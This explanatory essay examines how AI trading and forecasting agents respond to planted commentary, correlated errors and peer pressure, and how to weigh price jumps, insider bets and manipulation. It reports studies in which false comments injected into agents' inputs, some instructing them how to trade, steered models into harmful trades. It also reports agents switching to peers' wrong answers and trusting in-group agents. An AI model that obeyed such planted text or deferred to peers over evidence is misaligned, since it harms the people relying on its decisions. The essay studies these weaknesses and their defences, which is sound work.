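Lee and Park tested twelve models, and larger ones were not consistently more resistant to the gloomy remark. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the remark's effect on the study's index was 0.72 for the model with 7 billion parameters, 1.39 for 14 billion, 0.45 for 32 billion and 0.35 for 72 billion. Llama-3.1 70B still shifted by 1.88, compared with 2.76 for the 8B version. Most of the twelve are older models, and none is among the strongest of 2026.

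### Deleting the commentary

Lee and Park tried two defences. One cleaned the input before the agent read it, converting some number formats and deleting the line that contained the remark. With this defence, GPT-4o's profit rose from 3% to 104% of the competitive level, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rose from 79% to 130%.

The second defence let the agent read the remark but limited the price it could set. The price could not fall below cost or change by more than 15% in a round, and it had to stay between $1.00 and $2.50. With these limits, GPT-4o's profit reached only 18%, because a firm that never sells below cost can still earn almost nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5's profit was lower with the limits (44%) than without them.

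Deleting commentary worked so well because the experiment had made all commentary worthless. In a real market, demand changes, and a remark may be the first sign of it. Suppose demand is weak in 20% of weeks, and an honest analyst reports weakness in 70% of those weeks and, by mistake, in 10% of the others. The likelihood ratio of such a report is 7, so it raises the odds of weak demand from 1:4 to 7:4, which is a probability of 64%. If a rival makes the same remark every week, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

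An agent that deletes all commentary keeps its estimate of the probability of weak demand at 20% in both cases. If an agent keeps the commentary and considers the analyst and the rival equally likely to have written the remark, the probability of reading it is 85% when demand is weak and 55% when it is not, so the agent should raise its estimate to about 28%. That justifies checking the company's own recent sales and, at most, making a small price change.

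Lee and Park also found that simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of four open models could perfectly distinguish inputs with the tested alterations from normal ones. But the classifiers learned to detect the alterations, not whether a remark was false, so a similar tool might also flag an honest analyst's report of weaker demand.

### Weak use of prices, strong responses to words

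Claude 3.5 Sonnet made both kinds of mistake in Hansen and Lee's experiments. It almost always ignored the earlier trades when it valued the asset, although they were strong evidence about it. The colours meant only what the instructions said, but when they were reversed, the model traded the wrong way in every decision.

Galanis found that even the April 2026 models could not make the longest inferences from other traders' behaviour. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* reports that irrelevant cues changed the investment advice of GPT models as recent as GPT-5.4, even though their probability estimates stayed close to what Bayes' rule requires. An agent's stated probabilities are therefore not enough to show whether a cue will affect its decisions.

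Having both habits could be costly for the purchasing agent. Suppose the component's price falls to $8.80, and an automated market summary then includes a comment that demand seems to be softening. If the program that wrote the summary looked only at the price, the comment contains no information beyond the price drop. An agent with both habits would infer too little from the drop itself and then give the comment too much weight.

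## How much is it worth when many AI agents change their answer together?

An automated comment like that one may reach many agents at once. Suppose the purchasing agent subscribes to twenty AI forecasters that estimate what the component will cost in a month. On Monday they all expect about $10, and on Tuesday, after the fall to $8.80, they all expect about $9. If all twenty have read the same comment, they may share a single reason for the change, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seems.

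### The effective number of sources

Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of $1. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel out, and the average of twenty forecasts has a standard deviation of only 22 cents. Errors that the forecasters share do not cancel. If σ² is the variance of one forecast and r is the average correlation between two forecasters' errors, the average of n forecasts has a variance of

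σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The variance of an average of independent forecasts is σ² divided by their number. The n forecasters are therefore worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the effective number of sources, and the formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling. With r = 0.6, twenty forecasters count as 20 / 12.4, or about 1.6, and their average has a standard deviation of 79 cents.

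| Correlation of errors, r | 5 agents | 20 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many agents there are. Suppose one forecast of $9 would triple the odds that the component has lost value. If errors follow a bell curve, the same forecast from twenty independent agents would multiply the odds by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. With an effective number of 1.6, it would multiply them by about 6.

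The purchasing agent may run on a model much like the forecasters'. If it does, and it studies the market and also arrives at $9, it is in effect a twenty-first forecaster. This raises the effective number of independent forecasters only from 1.613 to 1.615, so the agent's own agreement should hardly make it more confident.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured r mainly by asking models to judge cases where the right answer is known. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Over 1,000 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time,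 no better than the best single model, whereas nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. Some questions are ambiguous, though, so the models may sometimes share a defensible reading rather than a mistake.

More accurate models can make more similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 independent models. The correlation was 0.20 among five weaker open-weight models and 0.07 between frontier and weaker models. A mixed panel of eleven counted as 3.8 independent models, but its majority was right slightly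 less often than that of the three frontier models (91.5% against 93.3%). An agent should therefore not choose its advisers for their independence alone.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found a similar pattern in trading decisions. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between price and value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models. Averaging them over any number of models would still leave about half the variance of a single model, so the group would be equivalent to at most about two independent models. The evidence is limited because seven models give only 21 overlapping pairs. The remaining parts may also include sensible responses to price trends or analysts' views as well as error.

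It is less clear whether getting forecasts from different companies helps. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations had an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. But Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation within one provider (0.40) as across providers (0.42), and Ross and colleagues found that a shared provider made no significant difference.

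The effective number also does not determine how likely a unanimous answer is to be right. Suppose 5% of yes-or-no questions contain a trap that misleads every agent, and on the rest each agent is independently right 95% of the time. One agent is then right about 90% of the time. If five agents all agree, they are right about 94% of the time, but if twenty all agree, they are right only 87% of the time. This is because at least one of the twenty would usually get a question wrong if it had no trap, so unanimity makes a trap more likely. The correlation here is about 0.49, so the formula counts twenty agents as about two, but that count does not show that unanimity among twenty is less reliable than unanimity among five.

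### Three ways to get the same Tuesday

The correlation describes the forecasters' usual habits and doesn't explain why they changed their forecasts on Tuesday. They may all have read a report, true or false, about a cheaper substitute. They may also have seen each other's forecasts and followed them.

If a common report caused the change, the forecasters should change their forecasts soon after they could have read it, including any that cannot see the others' forecasts. They should explain the change with the same facts, perhaps in the same words. This holds whether the report is true or false. But a real substitute will usually leave other traces, such as a catalogue entry or a laboratory's test results, so forecasters that search separately should begin to cite different sources. A false report is more likely to remain the only source, although websites that copy it can make it look like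 several sources.

Persuasion should take longer, because each forecaster changes its answer only after seeing others change theirs. Forecasters that can't see the others probably won't change their answers. Later explanations are likely to repeat earlier arguments or mention how many others agree, without adding facts. But if all the forecasters publish once a day, a chain of persuasion within that day may look like a single simultaneous change.

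An agent's stated reasons are a less reliable sign of influence than timing. They do sometimes reveal it. Hashemi and colleagues found that when recommendation counts were visible, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the songs' popularity in every log. But *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) describes earlier research in which a suggested answer steered a model's reasoning without appearing in it. An agent may also say it agrees while keeping some of its earlier view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of four open models and found that agents that gave in to a majority could still represent their original premise. The share that gave in ranged from 8% to 90%, and the trace of that premise was faintest in the model that gave in most.

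### Shared information, true and false

The AI traders in Ross and colleagues' market made its price more accurate when they were given an accurate value for the asset, and adding more traders improved the price further. The researchers then added eight comments to every trader's input in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value jumped from $100 to $120, a trader that believed the comments would have valued the asset at $92 to $96, so at a price of $100 it would have sold when it should have bought.

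With neutral comments, every order moved the price toward the true value. With false comments, that share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding more agents made the pricing error larger, and when AI agents made up the whole market, the average error was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the agents may partly have been obeying the comments rather than believing them.

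Agents can move together without anyone planting information. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song varied the fraction of retrieved documents that was the same for all trading agents. The agents saw identical cryptocurrency prices, followed the same risk limits and could not communicate. As the shared fraction rose from zero to one, the correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. If their errors were equally correlated, twenty agents would be worth about 11 independent agents when they shared no documents and 2.3 when they shared all of them. However, Song measured the correlation between actions, which good documents would also increase. Average profits did not systematically improve, which suggests that the added agreement brought little added accuracy.

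Using the same documents is a different risk from using the same model, and Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, separates the two in a simulation of automated wealth management. AI agents there form views on shares, check risk and trade for their clients. The average correlation between two agents' views is

(1 − h) × (c + (1 − c)H)

where h is the part of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances, c is the part of the rest that all models have in common, and H is the sum of the providers' squared market shares. With h = 0.4, c = 0.48 and H = 0.66, which is roughly the concentration among consumer chatbots, the correlation is 0.49, and any large number of agents counts as 2.0. If countless small providers split the market, H would be close to zero and the agents would still count as only 3.5. The 0.48 comes from Ross and colleagues' estimate,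 so these figures do not confirm that estimate independently.

Kohli then let a false, pessimistic report influence the agents' views for five days.

| Who receives the false report | Largest fall it causes in the market |
|---|---|
| Every provider, with one provider dominant | 1.22% |
| Every provider, with ten of equal size | 1.28% |
| Only a provider with 80% of the agents | 1.05% |
| Only a provider with 40% of the agents | 0.67% |
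| Only one of ten equal providers | 0.19% |

Spreading clients over many providers limits the damage from an error at one provider, but not from an error that reaches all of them.

Concentration on one model also did not increase market-wide selling in this simulation. When agents act on their views, they mostly move money from one share to another. They sell everything at once because their automatic risk rules respond to the same falling prices. Varying those rules, spreading out the trades and limiting the agents' share of trading cut extreme selling by 63%, while adding providers changed it by 0.2%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that a shared model creates a common exposure that adding agents cannot dilute. The simulation is consistent with that argument when applied to agents' views, but it suggests that a sudden joint sale may hardly reflect those views.

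### How easily models give way to each other

Hussain and Nielbo tested persuasion by asking 23 open-weight models questions, first alone and then alongside answers attributed to other models. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to the others' wrong one.

| What the other models did | Broad knowledge | Hard science | Recall of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gave a wrong answer | 11% | 37% | 43% |
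| Four gave the same wrong answer | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| The four claimed to be certain | 19% | 48% | 58% |
| The four gave a brief reason | 25% | 55% | 74% |

The models gave in to their peers most often on facts they could not work out for themselves. Next month's component price is also hard to check, so the forecasters could plausibly have persuaded one another. Telling the models to resist wrong peers also made them less willing to accept right ones. On the broad-knowledge test, the strongest published method saved 7.9 percentage points of correct answers but lost 15.3 points of corrections. Only step-by-step reasoning improved both resistance to wrong peers and acceptance of right ones, and only on subjects where the models could usually derive the answer.

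Current frontier models conform too, at least when several answers are reasonable. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked six models to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times each. They then gave each model a choice of words and told it that ten other participants had all picked one that the model itself chose less often. The models chose that word 49 percentage points more often if they had sometimes written it unprompted, with shifts ranging from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The shift was 30 points for a new word with nearly the same meaning as the model's favourite, and zero for one with a very different meaning. Ten participants had little more effect than five. A slightly different adjective is harmless, but the same conformity could move a forecast from $10 to $9, which is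 also plausible, though probably not to $2, which isn't.

How readily a model follows other agents also depends on whether they are labelled as part of its own group. In Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani's *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), twelve open-weight models faced seven peers that agreed on a wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7% when the labels put them in the model's own group, and 7.6% when the labels put them in another group. The groups could be as meaningless as "Blue" and "Green". Asking the models to reason first halved the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of the labels.

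Some changes that look like persuasion would have happened anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took questions on which five GPT-4o agents disagreed and asked each agent again under several conditions. When agents saw the others' answers, 47% changed their own, compared with 37% when they were only asked to reconsider. Agents switched to a peer's answer in 29% of the cases where they had kept their own on reconsideration. Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Across the whole test, the majority was right 77.35% of the time both after agents read each other's full reasoning and after they reconsidered alone. The rates vary widely by model. On reconsideration alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

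### From one agent's habits to a thousand changed answers

Agents that exchange answers can also waste independent evidence. Suppose 100 agents start with independent evidence and the group's final view is a weighted average of it. The effective number of independent agents is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If one prominent agent has half the influence and the other 99 share the rest equally, the group counts as only about four independent agents.

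Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguished between the peers an agent could read and those that influence it. They proved, for a simplified model, that if nearly all attention goes to a dominant source, the effective number of peers influencing an agent stays below a small limit however large the population grows. They also gave 24 agents different clues to a problem and put a confidently wrong agent in the most visible position. When each agent read only its most prominent peers, most groups got the answer wrong. Wider reading raised accuracy by up to 64 percentage points. The researchers' software decided which peers each agent read, so the experiment shows the effects of narrow attention but doesn't measure how narrowly agents read when they choose for themselves. Most of the agents also ran on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

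Measuring a single agent carefully enough can make cascades predictable. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after seeing how many of their contacts had shared it. The agents ran on another small model, mistral:7b. The researchers first asked one agent the same question 200 times for each combination of contacts and shares. When two of its ten contacts had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A rule based only on the fraction of contacts who had shared treats these cases as identical, and its predictions were often badly wrong.

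Each time another contact shares a post, an agent gets another chance to share it. If it has a 20% chance of sharing after the first contact does and a 40% chance after the second, the chance that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%. Baumann and Starnini fed such probabilities into a model of the network and predicted fairly accurately how far posts would spread in the full simulation. In one case, a random starting group of about 1.6% of agents led 73% to share, so an observer who counted about 730 shares would have been counting the results of 16 arbitrary ones. The shares were also poor evidence of what the agents believed, because the prompt told them to maximise engagement.

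Waiting for more agents does not reliably correct an early mistake. In the human version of the song experiment, later choices matched the songs' own appeal better than earlier choices did in 15 of 16 groups. Hashemi and colleagues found no consistent improvement among AI agents. When popular songs came first, the average change was close to zero. Longer runs might still have corrected early mistakes.

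### Could the agents simply be right together?

Good forecasters often agree because they are often right, so they shouldn't be discounted for agreeing. Three models that are each right 92% of the time would all be right in 78% of cases even if their errors were independent. A high rate of agreement is therefore no evidence of shared error, and the effective number of independent models has to be estimated from the correlation between their mistakes.

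Measuring how much agreement between agents is worth requires cases with known answers. If the three frontier judges in Hossain and colleagues' study had made independent errors, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93% of the time, hardly better than one judge. The difficulty of the questions seems to explain little of this shortfall. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, using the weaker models' results as a measure, the correlation between the frontier models' errors barely changed, from 0.465 to 0.467. In Guneet Kohli's study, difficulty explained only 7% of the majority's shortfall, or 14% with a finer measure of difficulty.

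The objection still has some force, because unanimous answers are usually right. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were correct 91% of the time. Independent judges would have been correct 99.99% of the time, so an agent that assumed independence would expect one mistake in 10,000 unanimous answers and get about one in eleven. An accuracy of 91% is good enough for choosing between two similar suppliers, but not for cancelling a year's orders.

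These studies tested answers, but the purchasing agent needs to know how far to trust changes in answers. It could record past occasions when the forecasters moved together and check what the component later cost. Suppose their joint changes were right 80% of the time, and changes by only one forecaster were right 75% of the time. The odds of being right would be 4 to 1 for joint changes and 3 to 1 for single ones, so the other nineteen forecasters would have added very little. The record should include cases where the news was false, because forecasters that react alike to true news may have an excellent record until the first false story reaches them all.

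Whoever runs the forecasters can also find out why they changed their forecasts by repeating Tuesday with copies of them. Some copies would see only the report, some only the other forecasts, and some neither. Suppose 80% of the copies that see only the report move to $9, compared with 30% of those that see only the forecasts and 10% of those that see neither. In that case, the report caused most of the change. The result would be the same if the report were false, so the purchasing agent would still have to check the report with someone who had not relied on it, such as an engineer who has tested the substitute.

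## What evidence separates information from manipulation, noise and error?

An engineer can test an alternative explanation only if somebody has proposed one. Most jumps come without a proposed explanation, so the agent has to start from base rates, meaning how often each kind of cause was behind past jumps.

### How often jumps have a visible reason

In *What Moves Stock Prices?* (1989), Cutler, Poterba and Summers read the New York Times's explanations for the 50 largest one-day moves in the US stock market since 1946. For many of those days, the explanation seemed too minor for the move. If anything, this method overstated the role of news, because a newspaper usually gives some reason the next morning. They also found it difficult to attribute more than about a third of the variation in stock returns to economic news.

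News explains an even smaller share of price jumps over shorter periods. *The endogenous dynamics of markets* (2010) reports that a typical stock makes seven or eight jumps a day, defined as moves more than four times the usual size, while news about the company appears about once every three days. That is more than 20 jumps for each news item, so news could explain only about 5% of them even if every item caused a jump.

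Larger jumps are more likely to have news behind them. The number of jumps above a given size s, measured in multiples of the usual move, shrinks roughly as s⁻⁴ for jumps without news and as s^(−2.7) for jumps with news. Extrapolating these patterns, the paper puts the point at which news jumps become the more common kind at about s = 60. This implies that

jumps with news / jumps without news = (s / 60)^1.3

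which is about 1 to 34 at s = 4 and 1 to 6 at s = 16. The figure of 60 lies far beyond anything in the data, but the direction matters for an agent that doesn't know whether to discount extreme moves or take them especially seriously. In shares, news seems to produce more than its usual part of the extreme ones.

Other researchers have found a much closer link between jumps and news. *The Arrival of News and Return Jumps in Stock Markets* (2019) cites several studies in which jumps tended to follow soon after news, and acknowledges that almost all jumps may result from news. Studies differ in their definition of a jump, the news they include and the time window they use to match the two. An agent should therefore take its base rate from its own market, using the same definition of a jump that triggers its inquiry.

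Price jumps with and without news also develop differently. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) found that volatility rises abruptly after news and then fades. Before a self-generated jump, volatility rises faster and faster, and it takes longer to fade afterwards. An agent without a news feed can therefore find some evidence of whether news caused a jump in the minutes before it.

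*Why have asset price properties changed so little in 200 years* (2016) concludes from the shortage of news that most price jumps come from feedback within the market. But a jump without public news can also come from a trader acting on information that hasn't been published yet. Such a trader may buy or sell in small pieces, which could produce the same gradual build-up as feedback.

For the same reason, an empty news search is weak evidence against private information. Suppose the purchasing agent would find nothing in 95% of cases where somebody knows about a cheaper substitute, and in 98% of cases where a distributor has merely raised cash. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.98, so even odds on private information become 49 to 51. An empty search a month later is stronger evidence. If four-fifths of such secrets come out within a month, the probability of still finding nothing is 0.2 under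 private information, and even odds fall to about 1 to 5.

### Six things to check

The table shows what each explanation would usually lead the agent to find.

| Evidence | Private information | Noise | Copying | Manipulation | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Sources agree | Sources agree | Sources agree | Sources agree, unless the feed is the target | Sources may disagree |
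| Related markets | Move too | Mostly still | Move if followers trade there | Mostly still | Mostly still |
| Later prices | Change lasts | Drift back | Overshoot, then partly return | Return once the manipulator stops | Return once someone fixes the fault |
| Volume and order flow | One-sided, often in small pieces | One-sided, often hurried | Builds after the price has moved | One-sided, then reversed | Strange sizes, or no trades at all |
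| Who traded | People with access or a good record | Forced sellers, index funds | Trend followers | Accounts with a stake elsewhere | One program, or nobody |
| Who gains | The trader, once the truth is out | Whoever takes the other side | Early traders | The trader, from others' reactions | Whoever takes the other side |

The data feed is the easiest thing to check. If a second source still shows $10.00 for the same exchange, one of the two is wrong or late. An order for a single unit at $8.80 costs little, and if it goes through, the price was real. A completed order rules out a reporting fault but not a faulty selling program. Agreement between sources doesn't rule out manipulation either, because a manipulator can trade on the exchanges that supply them.

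Related markets are better evidence when their prices have a separate reason to move. Other exchanges may copy the component's price automatically, in which case a fall on all of them is no stronger evidence than a fall on one. *Riding Wavelets* notes that even when several shares jump in the same minute, there is often no matching news. If a cheaper substitute is coming, though, the materials used to make it should become more expensive while the component becomes cheaper. A program that copies the component's price would not raise the price of those materials. A manipulator could buy those materials too, to make it look as if a substitute were coming, but this would take extra planning and money.

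How long a change lasts is more informative where other people could profit by reversing it. Suppose a manipulator holds the component at $8.80 by selling to anyone at that price. If it is really worth $10 and buyers take 500 units an hour, he loses $600 an hour. In a market with few buyers, maintaining the same false price may cost him nothing, as the small bets that distorted Manifold's prices for two months suggest. Persistence can also mislead because a price that began too low may become correct if it causes customers to redesign their products.

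Volume by itself is easy to fake. A trader can trade with himself repeatedly, paying only fees and leaving his holdings unchanged. Net selling is harder to fake because he has to give up the components. But a manipulator can split his sales into small pieces, as an informed seller would.

Someone can also manufacture a good trading record. They could open 64 accounts, have half of them bet on each side of an even-money question, and repeat this with the winning accounts. After six rounds, one account has a perfect record, and the bets have cost nothing apart from fees. A record is more convincing if the agent chose the account before the wins, or if one identifiable person made all the bets.

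Checking who gains from a price move usually flags too many traders, since an informed seller profits from a falling price just as a manipulator does. It helps to ask whether the trader would still make money if nobody reacted to the trades. An informed seller would, but a manipulator needs others to follow or a second contract whose payout depends on the price. An observer who cannot see a manipulator's other holdings may mistake the manipulator for an honest trader with an unpopular opinion.

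### From order flow to a probability

Easley, Kiefer, O'Hara and Paperman turned the order-flow test into a number in *Liquidity, Information, and Infrequently Traded Stocks* (1996). In their model, there is a probability α each day that some traders have private information. Those traders then place μ orders on average, all of them purchases if the news is good and all sales if it is bad. Other traders place an average of ε purchases and ε sales every day. The probability of informed trading, or PIN, is the expected number of informed orders divided by the expected total:

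PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

With α = 0.2, μ = 150 and ε = 100, PIN is 30 / 230, or 13%. Researchers estimate the three quantities by fitting the model to a long record of daily purchases and sales.

PIN describes an average day, whereas the purchasing agent needs to know about today. On a day with private information, 150 of about 350 orders are informed, or 43%, and on any other day none are. The model can help by comparing today's sales with the 250 it expects on a day with bad news and the 100 it expects otherwise. If orders arrive independently of each other, the likelihood ratio for n sales is

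2.5ⁿ × e^(−150)

For 160 sales this comes to about 1 to 30 against bad news. For 180 sales it is 3 million to 1 in favour.

Twenty extra sales don't justify that much confidence. The formula treats every order as a separate decision, but a distributor selling to make payroll may split one sale into 80 orders. PIN measures how lopsided trading tends to be and counts the lopsidedness as information, so a manipulator who sells steadily all day would raise it too.

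PIN is too slow for a market in which thousands of trades take place every minute. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara developed a faster version, VPIN, which they described in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High-Frequency World* (2012). It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, typically a fiftieth of an average day's trading, so the measure updates faster when the market is busy. VPIN is the average, over the most recent buckets, of

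|purchases − sales| / total volume

If 700 of the 1,000 contracts in a bucket are sales and 300 are purchases, that bucket contributes 0.4.

Since it is often unclear whether the buyer or the seller started a trade, the method estimates the split between purchases and sales from the change in price. When the price falls by one standard deviation, the method counts 84% of the volume as sales and 16% as purchases, an imbalance of 0.68. A fall of two standard deviations gives an imbalance of 0.95. So a volatile market can have a high VPIN even if no trader is informed.

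Easley and colleagues found that VPIN, a measure of order imbalance, was high in the hours before the flash crash of May 2010, and they suggested that regulators and traders could use it as a warning. Andersen and Bondarenko disputed this in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014). They found that VPIN peaked after the crash and predicted short-term volatility poorly, and they attributed most of its apparent success to a mechanical link with trading intensity. Easley and colleagues replied that the criticism misrepresented their measure.

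Base rates limit the value of such a warning even if Easley and colleagues are right. VPIN is in its top tenth 10% of the time. If a crash like the one in 2010 happened on one day in 1,000, and every crash followed a top-tenth reading, only about 1% of those readings would precede a crash. VPIN also would not show whether the sellers knew something, which is what the purchasing agent wants to find out.

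### A suspicious bet can be good evidence

In prediction markets, outsiders can often see individual bets, and some bets in 2026 looked suspiciously successful. In January, news organisations reported that a recently opened Polymarket account had bet roughly $30,000 that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, and won more than $400,000 when American forces captured him. The account must have paid an average of around 7 cents for each contract that paid out $1. Bets on war with Iran and on the next White House press secretary raised similar suspicions.

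When a new account bets on only one subject and stakes a large sum shortly before the event, somebody may have misused confidential information. The same features also suggest that the bet is right, which is useful to anyone who wants a forecast. Suppose a contract's price was 10% before a stranger bought heavily. If the stranger is an insider, the event has a 95% chance of happening. Otherwise, the chance is still 10%.

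| What the observer believes about the stranger | Probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 5% insider, 95% ordinary gambler | 14% |
| 40% insider, 60% ordinary gambler | 44% |
| 5% insider, 40% manipulator, 55% ordinary gambler | 14% |

An agent should therefore raise its forecast if it suspects insider trading, but not if it suspects manipulation. In the second row's case, an agent that ignores the trade as "improper" loses its best evidence. If the exchange later freezes the account and takes away the winnings, the event is no less likely to have happened.

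Evidence that clears a trader of suspicion can also make the bet seem less informative. Abrams showed that the winner of two Senate bets had a long history of large, risky trades, which made it less likely that the trader was an insider or that the bets contained information the polls did not. Some wins are also luck. If 1,000 new accounts each make one bet at 7 cents, and the people behind them know nothing useful about the outcome, about 70 will win.

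### Counting one cause once

Several of these tests may respond to the same thing. Suppose the purchasing agent finds heavy volume, one-sided order flow, a high VPIN and a price that is still low an hour later. In its experience, each of these has a probability of 0.6 after a jump caused by private information and 0.2 after one caused by noise, so each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the agent multiplies the four ratios together, even odds become 81 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

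But suppose all four results appear whenever one large seller is active, and none appears otherwise. Together they still have a probability of 0.6 under private information and 0.2 under noise, because after the first result, the other three only confirm that there is a large seller. The correct ratio is therefore 3, and the correct probability is 75%.

For any two results A and B, the correct calculation is

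ratio for A and B = ratio for A × ratio for B among cases where A has already appeared

Here the last factor is 1. The agent should ask how surprising each new result would be to somebody who already knew the earlier ones. Heavy trading by a seller already known to be large adds little information, but a rise in the price of the substitute's materials is new information. When an agent has too few past cases to estimate the second factor, it can group results that seem to share a cause and use only the strongest result from each group.

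### The fall in cryptocurrencies in December 2026

The tests are harder to apply to an event that is still unfolding. In early December 2026, bitcoin lost almost a third of its value within three days amid fears that AI had found weaknesses in encryption. Bitcoin owners use digital signatures to prove that they may spend their coins, so anyone who could forge a signature could take the coins.

This fall did have news behind it. The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging* and Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) report most of the sequence of events. Times are in New York time.

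| When | What the public knew | Bitcoin's price |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, about 9 p.m. | Funds were losing money to withdrawals, and investors feared higher interest rates | $59,600 |
| Night of December 2 | The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had made discoveries about encryption now in use, without saying which kinds. It and two other offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" | $56,300 |
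| December 3 | Eight large technology firms urged everyone to upgrade | Below $53,000 |
| December 4 | A rumour spread that OpenAI had proved a result about quantum computing. OpenAI denied it that evening | Below $50,000 |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but no immediate threat to the public | Low of $40,907, before the statement |

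Many exchanges and news services reported similar prices, so the feed was sound. Related markets show fairly clearly what worried traders. Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) reports that American shares were flat and gold rose on December 3, so this was not a general flight from risk. The Standard's *Bitcoin slides after encryption alert, Nvidia dips as CEO grilled* reports that two cybersecurity companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, gained about 14% each. BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin slides towards US$50,000* (2026) adds that Zcash, whose developers say they are working on protection against quantum computers, rose by about 30% in a day, and the smaller Quantus by nearly 40%.

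Given these moves, interest rates are unlikely to be the main cause. But the moves are weak evidence that anyone can forge a bitcoin signature, because traders who believed a false alarm would have bought the same shares and tokens. An agent also should not count each move as independent evidence, since they were probably all responses to the same few warnings.

Shares in quantum-computing companies had gained about 40% that week, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *OpenAI量子破解谣言来袭 比特币暴跌量子计算股重挫* (2026), presumably because traders expected quantum machines to break bitcoin. Friday's rumour was that ordinary computers can efficiently do anything a quantum computer can, which would make quantum machines much less valuable. Shares in three of the companies then fell by more than 10%. The NSA's warning had not hurt these shares, so Friday's fall suggests that some traders were acting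 on the rumour.

Bitcoin kept falling after OpenAI denied the rumour. Traders may not have believed the denial, or they may still have been worried about the NSA's warning. Forced liquidations could also have pushed the price down without anyone's beliefs changing. *一则传闻引爆币圈恐慌！比特币加速“失血” 原因找到了？* (2026), from the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网, cites CoinGlass's count of more than $3.9 billion in forced liquidations within 24 hours, affecting nearly 530,000 traders.

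International Business Times' *Bitcoin Plunged as AI Threat Sparked Crypto Sell-Off* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's price was back above $48,000 by Monday, December 7. It had then recovered nearly two-fifths of its loss since the evening of December 2. Forced selling that deepened a fall begun by real news would likely lead to a partial recovery, but so would false news that traders were slow to dismiss.

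The records of who traded are inconclusive. On the night of the warning, six addresses that had been inactive for about 17 years moved roughly 300 bitcoin, worth about $17 million. The first transfer came more than two hours after the price began to fall, so these coins did not start the fall. An early owner may have been moving coins somewhere safer or preparing to sell. The public blockchain shows where coins go but not why. The Jerusalem Post explains that a theft with a forged signature could look like a normal transfer.

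Motives are also weak evidence. People who had bet against bitcoin gained from the alarm, while the head of Coinbase, an exchange that earns money from trading, said there was no immediate threat. In *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem*, Sabin (2026) describes how executives and influencers offered alarming interpretations when details were missing. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, suggested in a post he later deleted that the findings were worse than breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. All of this could have happened without anyone planning to move the price, and the evidence made public by December 7 does not establish manipulation.

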